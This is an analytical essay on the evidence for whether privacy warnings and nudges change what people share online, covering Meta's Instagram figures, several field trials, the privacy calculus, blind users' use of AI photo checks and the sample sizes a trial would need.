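Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (July 2025) reported that in May, people who saw the warning about forwarding a suspected nude decided against it around 45% of the time. In June, over 40% of the blurred images that people received stayed blurred. Meta also reported that 99% of people had kept nudity protection turned on.

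The 45% figure records what people did, which makes it more relevant to behaviour than anything people said in the Imago Obscura or VeilLens studies. But it isn't the effect of the warning, because Meta reported no control group. Some people would have stopped without a warning because they had tapped the wrong picture, chosen the wrong friend or changed their mind. The effect is the difference:

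effect of the warning = 45% − share who would have stopped anyway

If 5% of people would have stopped anyway, the warning prevented 40 forwards in every 100 attempts. If 30% would have stopped, it prevented 15. If 50% would have stopped, the warning increased forwarding. That last case seems unlikely, since most people who tap "forward" presumably mean to, but the figure alone doesn't rule it out. People who forward a nude are deciding about someone else's privacy, much like the people who rated memes in Amon and colleagues' experiment, where a reminder made sharing more likely.

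The percentage also seems to be based on attempts rather than people or pictures. If someone cancels after the warning and forwards the same picture a minute later, that adds one stop and one forward, or 50%, even though the picture was sent. Someone who takes a screenshot and sends it through another app might count as having stopped. But the detector must sometimes mistake an innocent picture for a nude, and people who forward such a picture are right to ignore the warning.

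Meta could have measured the message's effect by withholding it from a small random group and counting how many of them completed the forward. Withholding a safety feature from teenagers for research would be hard to defend, but the company could have tested it on adults or used the months between the first tests and the general release. If Meta had chosen at random who got the feature first, the people still waiting for it could have served as a control group.

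The other two figures are even weaker evidence about sharing. An image can stay blurred because the recipient didn't want to see it or because they never opened the conversation. The blur still has an advantage over an ordinary warning, since a recipient who does nothing never sees the picture. The 99% figure partly reflects the default setting, because keeping a feature on takes no effort and many people may never have looked for the switch.

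Meta gave no figure for people who saw a warning before sending their own nude. Their situation is closer to the father's, since he is deciding about a family picture he took himself.

According to the same announcement, teenagers and young adults saw one million notices in June that the person they were chatting with might be in another country. One in ten tapped on the notice to learn what they could do. Some of the others may have understood it without help, but if a photo warning hides its explanation behind a tap, most people will probably not read the explanation.

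### What an audit found about Instagram's safety features

Meta's figures depend on the feature working as the company describes it. An independent audit in September 2025 gives some reason to doubt that it does. According to Malwarebytes, the auditors found that fewer than one in five of 47 safety features that Instagram had promoted for teenagers worked as described.

Malwarebytes doesn't say whether nudity protection was one of the 47, so the result doesn't show that the blurring or the forwarding message failed. But the result does mean that a company's description of a safety feature is weak evidence of what teenagers see on their phones. If the detector misses many nudes, the people who forward those never get a warning, and the 45% figure leaves out their forwards.

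### Showing Facebook users their audience

University researchers recorded how people respond to privacy messages long before Meta published its figures. They called the messages nudges, meaning design changes that steer people without removing any options.

The idea for the Facebook trials came from research on posts people regretted. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues report that 66 of 321 people surveyed said they had posted something on a social network and regretted it. Some of the regrets in their research involved photos. One man put up pictures from a wild party, then realised that his profile was public. Another person lost a job over a photo of them smoking a hookah. People often hadn't thought about who could see a post, or had written it while angry or excited.

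*Privacy Nudges for Social Media* (Wang, Leon and colleagues, 2013) tested three nudges in a trial with 21 Facebook users. The first showed the profile pictures of five randomly chosen people who could see the post. The second delayed each post by ten seconds so that the user could cancel or edit it. The third combined this delay with a comment on the post's tone, such as a warning that others might find it negative. Participants used Facebook normally for about 11 days, then with one of the nudges for about 12.

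The paper lists how many posts and comments each person made. Adding these up for each nudge gives the following daily averages.

| Nudge | People | Posts per day before | Posts per day with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from the audience | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Ten-second delay | 7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Delay and comment on tone | 8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The fall in posting in the two groups with a delay may have other causes. In the group with only a delay, one man accounts for more than two thirds of the drop, from 114 posts to 17. He said the delay had made him realise that many of his posts were unnecessary. He also complained that the software was "eating my posts", and a fault did stop some posts from appearing in both groups with a delay. The group that saw faces didn't have that fault, and its members posted slightly more than before.

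People can also share less sensitive content just by posting less, without being more careful about what they post. One woman who received comments on tone went from 69 posts to 24, and the number of instances of sensitive content the researchers found fell from 13 to 7. But the rate rose from 19 to 29 per 100 posts.

The trial found no reliable average effect, and Wang and colleagues didn't claim that the nudges had caused any of these changes. They ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small and so many other things could have affected what people posted. In the introduction to their article on regrets, they report that the nudge had no statistically significant effect, but in the methods section they repeat that they ran no tests.

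The individual cases are more informative. One woman saw a face she didn't recognise and changed a post's audience from all her friends to friends except acquaintances. Another was about to post a snide remark when a colleague's picture appeared, and she cancelled the post. The faces worked for them because they made the audience concrete, much as a correct inference makes a location risk concrete. A picture of a former colleague who can see the post might give the father a better reason to limit the audience than a general statement about strangers.

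Others ignored the nudges, some after only a few days. One man was so annoyed by a comment on his swearing that he complained in a post and talked about publishing a string of bad words to see what Facebook would do. This looks like reactance, prompted by a warning that contained a judgement of him rather than information.

The team published a second trial in 2014, with 28 people over six weeks. It combined the faces with the delay and recorded behaviour more thoroughly, and the team checked daily that changes to Facebook hadn't broken the software. Some people edited or cancelled posts, but Cranor, who worked on both trials, says it was still difficult to measure a significant change in behaviour with a small sample. Posts that people regret are also fairly rare, so even a nudge that prevented half of them would have prevented few in six weeks.

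### Daily messages about app permissions

A trial of phone permissions gave clearer evidence that users took action. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days. For the first week, the researchers only recorded which apps accessed personal data. They then gave participants AppOps, a tool for blocking an app's access to data such as location or contacts. For the last eight days, participants also received a daily message with the number of times apps had accessed a particular kind of data and a button that opened AppOps.

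The tool was useful even without the messages. In the week after the researchers announced it, 15 people blocked a total of 272 permissions. But the share of participants who opened it fell from 39% on the third day of that week to 4% on the last day.

During the last eight days, when participants received daily messages, 16 people blocked another 122 permissions. They made 95 of these changes within ten minutes of opening the settings from a message. Five of the 16 had blocked nothing the week before. The study had no separate control group, but use of AppOps was declining before the messages began, so it is unlikely that so many people would have returned to it unprompted.

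The records also show that participants opened the settings after 53 (42%) of the 125 messages they received, chose "keep sharing" after 31 and did not respond to 41. Only 17 messages (14%) led to a block within ten minutes. If a company reported only how often people opened the settings, the messages would look about three times as effective at prompting immediate protective action as they were. The other messages weren't necessarily failures, because some people checked their settings and found nothing they wanted to change.

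People who dismissed a message hadn't always accepted the risk. One woman chose "keep sharing" because she was at work and had no time. Another participant was out running when a message covered his running app, and he closed the message without reading it. A photo warning appears while someone is deciding whether to share, which should make it easier to act on. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the decision could cancel the notice's effect.

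Participants received messages about the same kind of data twice, four days apart. They opened the settings in response to the first in 23 of 41 cases (56%), and to the second in 11 of 41 (27%). Habituation may explain the drop, but people who had just reviewed their location settings also had little reason to do so again. The second explanation would apply less often to photos, because each new picture can disclose something different.

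All eight interviewees said that the numbers had caught their attention. One had learned that apps had accessed his data 4,182 times and said it felt like "being followed by my own phone". The numbers were counts of events that had already happened on his phone, so they were easier to understand than the estimates of identification risk that confused Krsek and colleagues' participants.

Blocking an app is also much less of a burden than changing a photo. Many participants blocked apps they never used, and only a few later restored a permission because something had stopped working. The block stayed in place without further effort, whereas the father would have to decide again for each new photo.

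### Later trials of location and Instagram warnings

Ghosh and Singh (2022), in *Not all my friends are friends*, also tested showing people their audience, this time comparing randomly assigned groups. For six weeks they followed 35 people who used Facebook check-ins to announce where they were. Every morning for one of those weeks, a phone notification reminded participants who could see their check-ins. One group saw the faces of three acquaintances they rarely interacted with, another saw close friends and a third saw only generic icons.

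Ghosh and Singh conclude that reminding people of a forgotten audience can significantly affect how they disclose their location. This is encouraging, especially since the reminder came in the morning rather than at check-in. But each group had only about 12 people, and even those who saw icons were told that all their Facebook friends could see their location. The trial therefore tested whose faces to show, not whether a warning is better than none. A check-in also states the location openly, so participants didn't need to learn that a picture could disclose it.

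The trial closest to photo sharing is *ENAGRAM* (2022), in which 22 Instagram users spent seven days with an app of the same name that the researchers built to test nudges. Eleven users saw a nudge that included information about risks, and the other 11 saw the same nudge without it. Because everyone saw a nudge, the trial can show whether risk information adds to its effect, but not whether the nudge itself works. With groups this small, the researchers would also have a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. By comparison, the reminder in Amon and colleagues' experiment had an effect of 0.33.

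A trial of VLM warnings would need far more people. Suppose that 12% of unwarned users protect a risky photo and a warning raises this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with one photo per person, researchers would need about 325 people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.08² ≈ 325

That is more than ten times the number of participants in any of these field trials, but a social network could recruit them quickly. Instagram showed its notice about chat partners in other countries a million times in one month.

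## Why people who see a risk may still post

People sometimes read a warning, believe it and post the photo anyway. Most studies of photo warnings can't explain why, because they didn't record whether anyone posted. Ostendorf, Meier and Brand (2022) did record this in *Self-Disclosure on Social Networks*, a randomised experiment with written posts. The table compares their experiment with the main studies of photo and privacy warnings.

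| Study | Who took part | Whose photo or post | What the researchers measured | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 19 Instagram users | Their own photos | Awareness, intention | No |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 15 students and researchers | Their own photos | Awareness, perceived risk | No |
| Jin and colleagues | 25 people | Prepared examples | Awareness, preferred version (leakage in a separate test without users) | No |
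| Radway and colleagues | 465 US adults | Their own phone data, including up to ten photos | Comfort with sharing, intention | No |
| Amon and colleagues | 379 online workers | Strangers' memes | Intention | Yes |
| Washburn and colleagues | 395 people | Strangers' memes | Intention | Yes |
| Meta | Instagram users | Suspected nudes they had received | Action | None reported |
| Wang, Leon and colleagues | 21 Facebook users | Their own posts | Action | No |
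| Ostendorf and colleagues | 551 social network users in Germany | Their own written posts on a mock network | Action | Yes |

None of the studies in the table has both a control group and a record of what people did with their own photos, so the evidence on why people post despite seeing a risk is mostly indirect.

### Fewer posts, but just as much detail

Ostendorf and colleagues built a mock social network called AHOY! and asked participants to imagine joining a trend of posting about daily life in the pandemic. Participants could fill in a form and publish the post, or cancel. About half of them, chosen at random, saw a red box above the form that listed possible harm from other users, the platform and third parties.

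Of the 269 people who saw the warning, 189 posted (70%). Of the 282 who didn't see it, 225 posted (80%). The paper reports a 40% reduction in the odds of posting, which sounds larger because odds divide the number of people who posted by the number who didn't:

with the warning: 189 / 80 ≈ 2.36

without it: 225 / 57 ≈ 3.95

ratio: 2.36 / 3.95 ≈ 0.60

The share of people who posted fell by only about 12%, and most of those who saw the warning still posted.

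Among the people who posted, the warning did not significantly change how much they disclosed. They filled in an average of 3.9 of five identifying details, such as name and workplace, with the warning and 4.1 without it. Seeing examples of other people's posts had a clearer effect. Participants who saw detailed examples shared about 7.7 pieces of information about their feelings and daily lives, compared with 4.8 for those who saw no examples.

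Participants' real friends could not see these posts, so participants had less to gain or lose than on a real network. A quarter of those who posted set the audience to "only me", which a simple count of posts would not show.

### Weighing the risk and accepting it

One explanation for posting after a warning is the privacy calculus, the theory that people compare the benefits they expect from disclosing something with the costs and disclose it if the benefits are larger. In its simplest form, someone posts if:

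benefit > probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose the father values sharing the picnic photo at 10 points and would count a burglary as a loss of 5,000. If he thinks the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 5 points, so he posts. A warning that raises his estimate to 1 in 400 makes the expected loss 12.5 points, so he doesn't post. But if the warning raises his estimate only to 1 in 600, the expected loss is 8.3 points and he still posts, even though the warning has corrected his view of the risk.

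Three people in the phone app study told Ma and colleagues that they knew what their posts disclosed and often weren't very worried. One of them, who sometimes posted restaurant meals, said "it's not that serious". Some PRIVA-SEE participants didn't plan to change how they handled permissions. Some of these were already careful, and most of the others were comfortable because the inferences about them were harmless, wrong or too general to identify them. Only 5.4% of all participants said they generally didn't care about their data privacy.

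The AHOY! results also fit the theory. Each extra point of perceived benefit on a five-point scale was associated with twice the odds of posting, and each extra point of perceived risk with odds about a third lower. Many people saw a risk and posted anyway. Those who posted rated the risks at 3.74 on average, not far below the 4.00 average among those who didn't.

However, participants gave these ratings after they had decided, and someone who had just posted may have played down the risk to justify it. The theory can also explain almost any decision afterwards, because if somebody posts, the benefits must have seemed larger than the risks. A fairer test would record the benefits and risks people expect before they decide, then check whether these predict what they do.

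### When the reward comes first

The father might get his first replies within minutes, while any harm is uncertain and may come much later. If he gives future harm only half its proper weight, he counts 12.5 points of harm as 6.25 and posts. If he had decided a week earlier, when the replies were also some way off, he might have chosen differently. On this account, he isn't carefully weighing the benefit against the harm, and he may regret the post.

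Ostendorf and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. They cite earlier findings that perceived benefits are more closely related to disclosure than perceived risks are, and that talking about oneself activates brain regions involved in reward. They argue that people reflect to some extent on whether to post, but decide how much to say mostly on impulse. They base this on their finding that the warning affected only whether participants posted, while other people's posts affected how much participants said.

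That evidence is weak, because copying others can be a sensible way to learn what is normal on an unfamiliar network. Participants who described themselves as intuitive decision-makers were also no more likely to post and didn't disclose significantly more. To test whether immediate rewards are why people ignore warnings, researchers could have some people decide about a post that will appear immediately and others about one that will appear next week. If so, the same warning should stop more of the delayed posts.

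### Lack of skill or time

Other people may want to protect a photo but not succeed. Even the experienced editors in the Imago Obscura study had trouble selecting the right object, and a woman in the app permissions trial dismissed a message because she was at work.

In the VeilLens user study, the researchers had already edited the pictures, yet participants preferred the unedited version in 44 of 150 choices. Neither the effort of editing nor a lack of skill can explain those choices. The participants may have disliked the edits, or they may not have minded the privacy leak because the photos weren't theirs.

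Users rated Imago Obscura 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but were less sure that they would use it often. Making a tool easier to use removes one obstacle, but people still need a reason to open it before posting an ordinary holiday picture.

Lack of time might be simpler to deal with. An app could save the photo as a draft and repeat the warning in the evening, when the user may be less rushed.

### Privacy fatigue and habituation

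Ma and colleagues describe privacy fatigue as a state of exhaustion in which people become less willing to protect themselves even though they know the risks. They link it to complicated privacy settings that differ between services. A fatigued user may read a warning, believe it and still decide that protection isn't worth the trouble. Fatigue is a broader problem than habituation, in which users dismiss warnings without reading them.

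The evidence for habituation is stronger. Brain scans have shown it, most people in the pop-up experiment missed a changed message in an ordinary window, and users of the permissions tool opened the second message about the same data half as often as the first. None of these studies used photo warnings, which could hold attention better if each one contains different information about a new picture.

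The photo studies offer only hints about fatigue. One participant in the phone app study wondered whether social networks could still work out his location from his mobile carrier or his followers, even with location access turned off. Someone who believes that has less reason to crop a bus stop out of a photo. Ma and colleagues logged every photo that participants analysed, but they published only totals for the two weeks, not the daily counts that could have shown whether interest faded.

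The usual remedy for habituation, making people type something before they can continue, could worsen fatigue. It gets them to notice the message but adds to the work of protecting themselves. Researchers could tell the two problems apart by asking people who dismiss a warning what it said. Habituated users wouldn't know, while fatigued users could repeat it and explain why they had given up.

### The dispute over the privacy paradox

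Researchers disagree about what the "privacy paradox", the mismatch between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour, shows. Some see it as a failure of self-control or understanding. Others doubt that there is much of a paradox, because a general question about privacy measures something different from a decision about one photo. The father can truthfully say that privacy matters to him while thinking of his bank details, and then post the picnic photo.

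*A Multimodal AI Approach for Predicting Personal Privacy Preferences in Photo Sharing* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second view. It analysed a survey in which 486 people described their attitudes to privacy and rated how comfortable they were with 16 photo-sharing scenarios. It found that people's statements were often inconsistent with their own ratings, and that many statements were too vague to show how the person decided.

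The ratings that the paper calls "actual decisions" are survey answers, and nobody posted anything, so the analysis can't show that people act against their stated preferences. It does show that a person's general statement can conflict with their answers about particular photos, so it would not be surprising if such statements also conflicted with behaviour.

Niu and colleagues then had an open VLM predict whether each person would be comfortable with each scenario.

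| What the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The person's statement about privacy | 67.3% |
| The person's ratings of other scenarios | 76.0% |
| A description of the scenario, with nothing about the person | 78.1% |
| The researchers' combined method | 84.5% |

Judging from the paper's other figures, about 74% of the ratings fell on the same side, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have been more accurate than the one that used people's statements. If a tool asked the father once how much he values privacy, his answer would be little help in predicting which photos he wants to protect.

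Better questions wouldn't close the whole gap between seeing a risk and acting on it, though. The AHOY! questionnaire asked about the risks of that specific network, and the correlation between perceived risk and posting was still only −0.19. In the research that Ostendorf and colleagues review, some studies find that privacy intentions carry over into behaviour, while others find a gap.

### When posting after a warning is a reasonable choice

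People can use a warning properly and still post, as long as they understand what the photo reveals and have a practical way to change it. The woman in the phone app study who tagged locations to help her remember events had a good reason to disclose them. A study that counts only protective actions would record her next tagged post as a failure, although warnings are meant to let people decide for themselves.

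This argument depends on the warning being accurate. If the warning mentions the gate but misses a street sign, the father has accepted a smaller risk than the one he is taking. The argument is also weaker if he is likely to regret the post, as he might if he was swayed by the prospect of quick replies.

A more serious objection is that other people may bear the risk. The father can accept a burglary risk for himself, but his daughter hasn't agreed to have her face online. He also can't assume she would feel as he does. Niu and colleagues found that preferences varied between people even in the same situation.

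A good warning might not change how many photos people post. Suppose people would post 50 of 100 photos without warnings. With warnings, they hold back ten that they would have regretted posting and post ten others that turn out to be harmless. They still post 50, but they have made better choices. To detect this, researchers would have to record which photos people posted and ask them some weeks later whether they stood by each decision.

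### Blind and low-vision people

Unlike a sighted parent, a blind parent may not know whether a photo shows a child, a document or a pile of laundry, so posting it may not mean that they have accepted the risk.

Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already used AI tools. Many used them to check the background of a photo before posting. One woman, who doesn't share pictures of her child, asked whether a photo from a dinner showed a child. She used to send photos to her mother or a friend to make sure no underwear was hanging behind her, and now asks an AI model. A man checked that his apartment number wasn't visible in a picture taken outside his home.

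These people had already decided what they wanted to hide and needed to know whether it was in the picture. They didn't need a warning to make them think about privacy. Their accounts suggest that people act on information about a photo when it answers a question they care about, but Sharma and colleagues relied on interviews and didn't check the photos.

AI models sometimes give blind users unreliable or incomplete descriptions. One participant photographed a pregnancy test several times and got a positive reading, then got a negative one from more photos. Another complained that cautious descriptions such as "two people" did not say who was who. A blind user knows where their photo was taken and can judge a model's guess about the location, but can't easily confirm that a number plate is out of sight. False reassurance is therefore a greater danger for blind users.

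Sending a photo to an AI company can also seem as risky as posting it. One man said he wouldn't let an AI tool process a picture of a friend's birthday at an expensive restaurant, and wouldn't post it either, because he feared losing his disability benefits. He worried about what someone might infer from the photo, even though nothing in it would be secret.

*Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (Das, Firuj and colleagues, 2026) studied how editing images affects blind people's comfort with sharing them. (This Das is not the co-author of *Imago Obscura*.) The researchers described 20 sensitive images aloud to 20 blind and visually impaired people aged 20 to 31. To explain the editing methods, they compared blurring to a voice on a bad line and masking to the beep that hides private details in a recording. Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each image with family, friends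 and strangers, first unedited and then with their preferred edit.

Comfort, rated on a seven-point scale, rose significantly for all ten kinds of content and all three audiences. The table gives median ratings for three of the kinds of content.

| Content | Family: before → after | Strangers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 6 → 7 | 4 → 6.75 |
| Private area at home | 2.5 → 6.75 | 1 → 4 |
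| Identity information, such as a passport | 4 → 7 | 1 → 3 |

Across the ten kinds of content, median comfort rose by an average of 3.3 points for family and 2.8 for strangers, although Das and colleagues write that comfort increased most with strangers. After editing, participants were still uncomfortable showing strangers identity information.

The study used images that weren't the participants' own, recorded no posts, and didn't test whether the edits protected anyone. For identity information, participants gave blurring a median rating of 7 and masking 2.5, although a mask covers the text completely and Imago Obscura rates blurring as weak. Participants couldn't inspect the result. A tool that offered the edit they liked best could therefore make them feel safe while leaving a passport partly readable.

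### How much exposure a warning might remove

Small losses at each step can leave a warning tool with a modest overall effect. As an illustration, take 100 risky photos that people would otherwise post, and count the leakage from each unedited photo as one unit. Suppose that a tool detects 70% of the risks, owners act on 45% of the warnings and editing removes 64% of the leakage:

0.70 × 0.45 × 0.64 ≈ 0.20

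Total exposure falls by about 20%. But if the tool also makes people comfortable enough to post 25 photos they would have withheld, and each still leaks 0.36 units after editing, those photos add 9 units:

100 − 20.2 + 9 = 88.8

The reduction is now only about 11%. About 56 such photos would cancel it completely (20.2 / 0.36).

The inputs come from different settings, so the result is not a forecast. The 0.70 is Imago Obscura's accuracy in identifying sensitive objects, the 0.45 is Meta's figure for the share of people who stopped after a warning about forwarding a suspected nude, and the 0.64 and 0.36 come from VeilLens's location test on street photos. The 0.70 and 0.45 are probably too high for this purpose, because Imago Obscura found only 53% of the objects that people had labelled sensitive, and some of Meta's users would have stopped without a warning.

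The table changes one input at a time. The third row covers the case where habituation halves the response, as it may have done in the permissions trial.

| Assumption | Reduction in exposure | Reduction if people also post 25 withheld photos | Withheld photos that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 11% | 56 |
| Tool detects 53% of risks | 15% | 6% | 42 |
| Owners act on 22% of warnings | 10% | 1% | 27 |
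| Editing removes 90% of leakage | 28% | 26% | 284 |

Better editing reduces leakage both from photos that people would have posted anyway and from those they would have withheld. If the tool missed the risks in the withheld photos, posting about 20 of them unedited would cancel the original reduction. People presumably withhold their most sensitive photos, so counting every photo equally may understate the harm from posting the withheld ones.

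### How many people a trial would need

To find out whether a warning reduces posting, researchers need far more people than most of these studies had. Suppose that people post 50% of risky photos without a warning and 45% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one photo per person, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people

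That makes about 3,120 people in total. Detecting a fall to 40% would require only about 385 people per group, because doubling the effect cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter. The AHOY! experiment, with about 275 people per group, was just large enough to detect the ten-point difference it found.

Asking each person about several photos helps, but less than one might expect, because some people post nearly everything and others hardly anything. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.3, ten photos would provide as much information as about 2.7 photos from different people:

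10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7

Each group would then need about 580 people instead of 156.

The trial would also have to limit its comparison to photos the detector flags. If one photo in five were risky and the warning affected only those, posting across all photos would fall from 50% to 49%, and detecting that difference would take about 39,200 people per group with one photo each. Researchers could run the detector silently in the control group, record which photos would have triggered a warning, and compare those with the flagged photos in the group that sees warnings.
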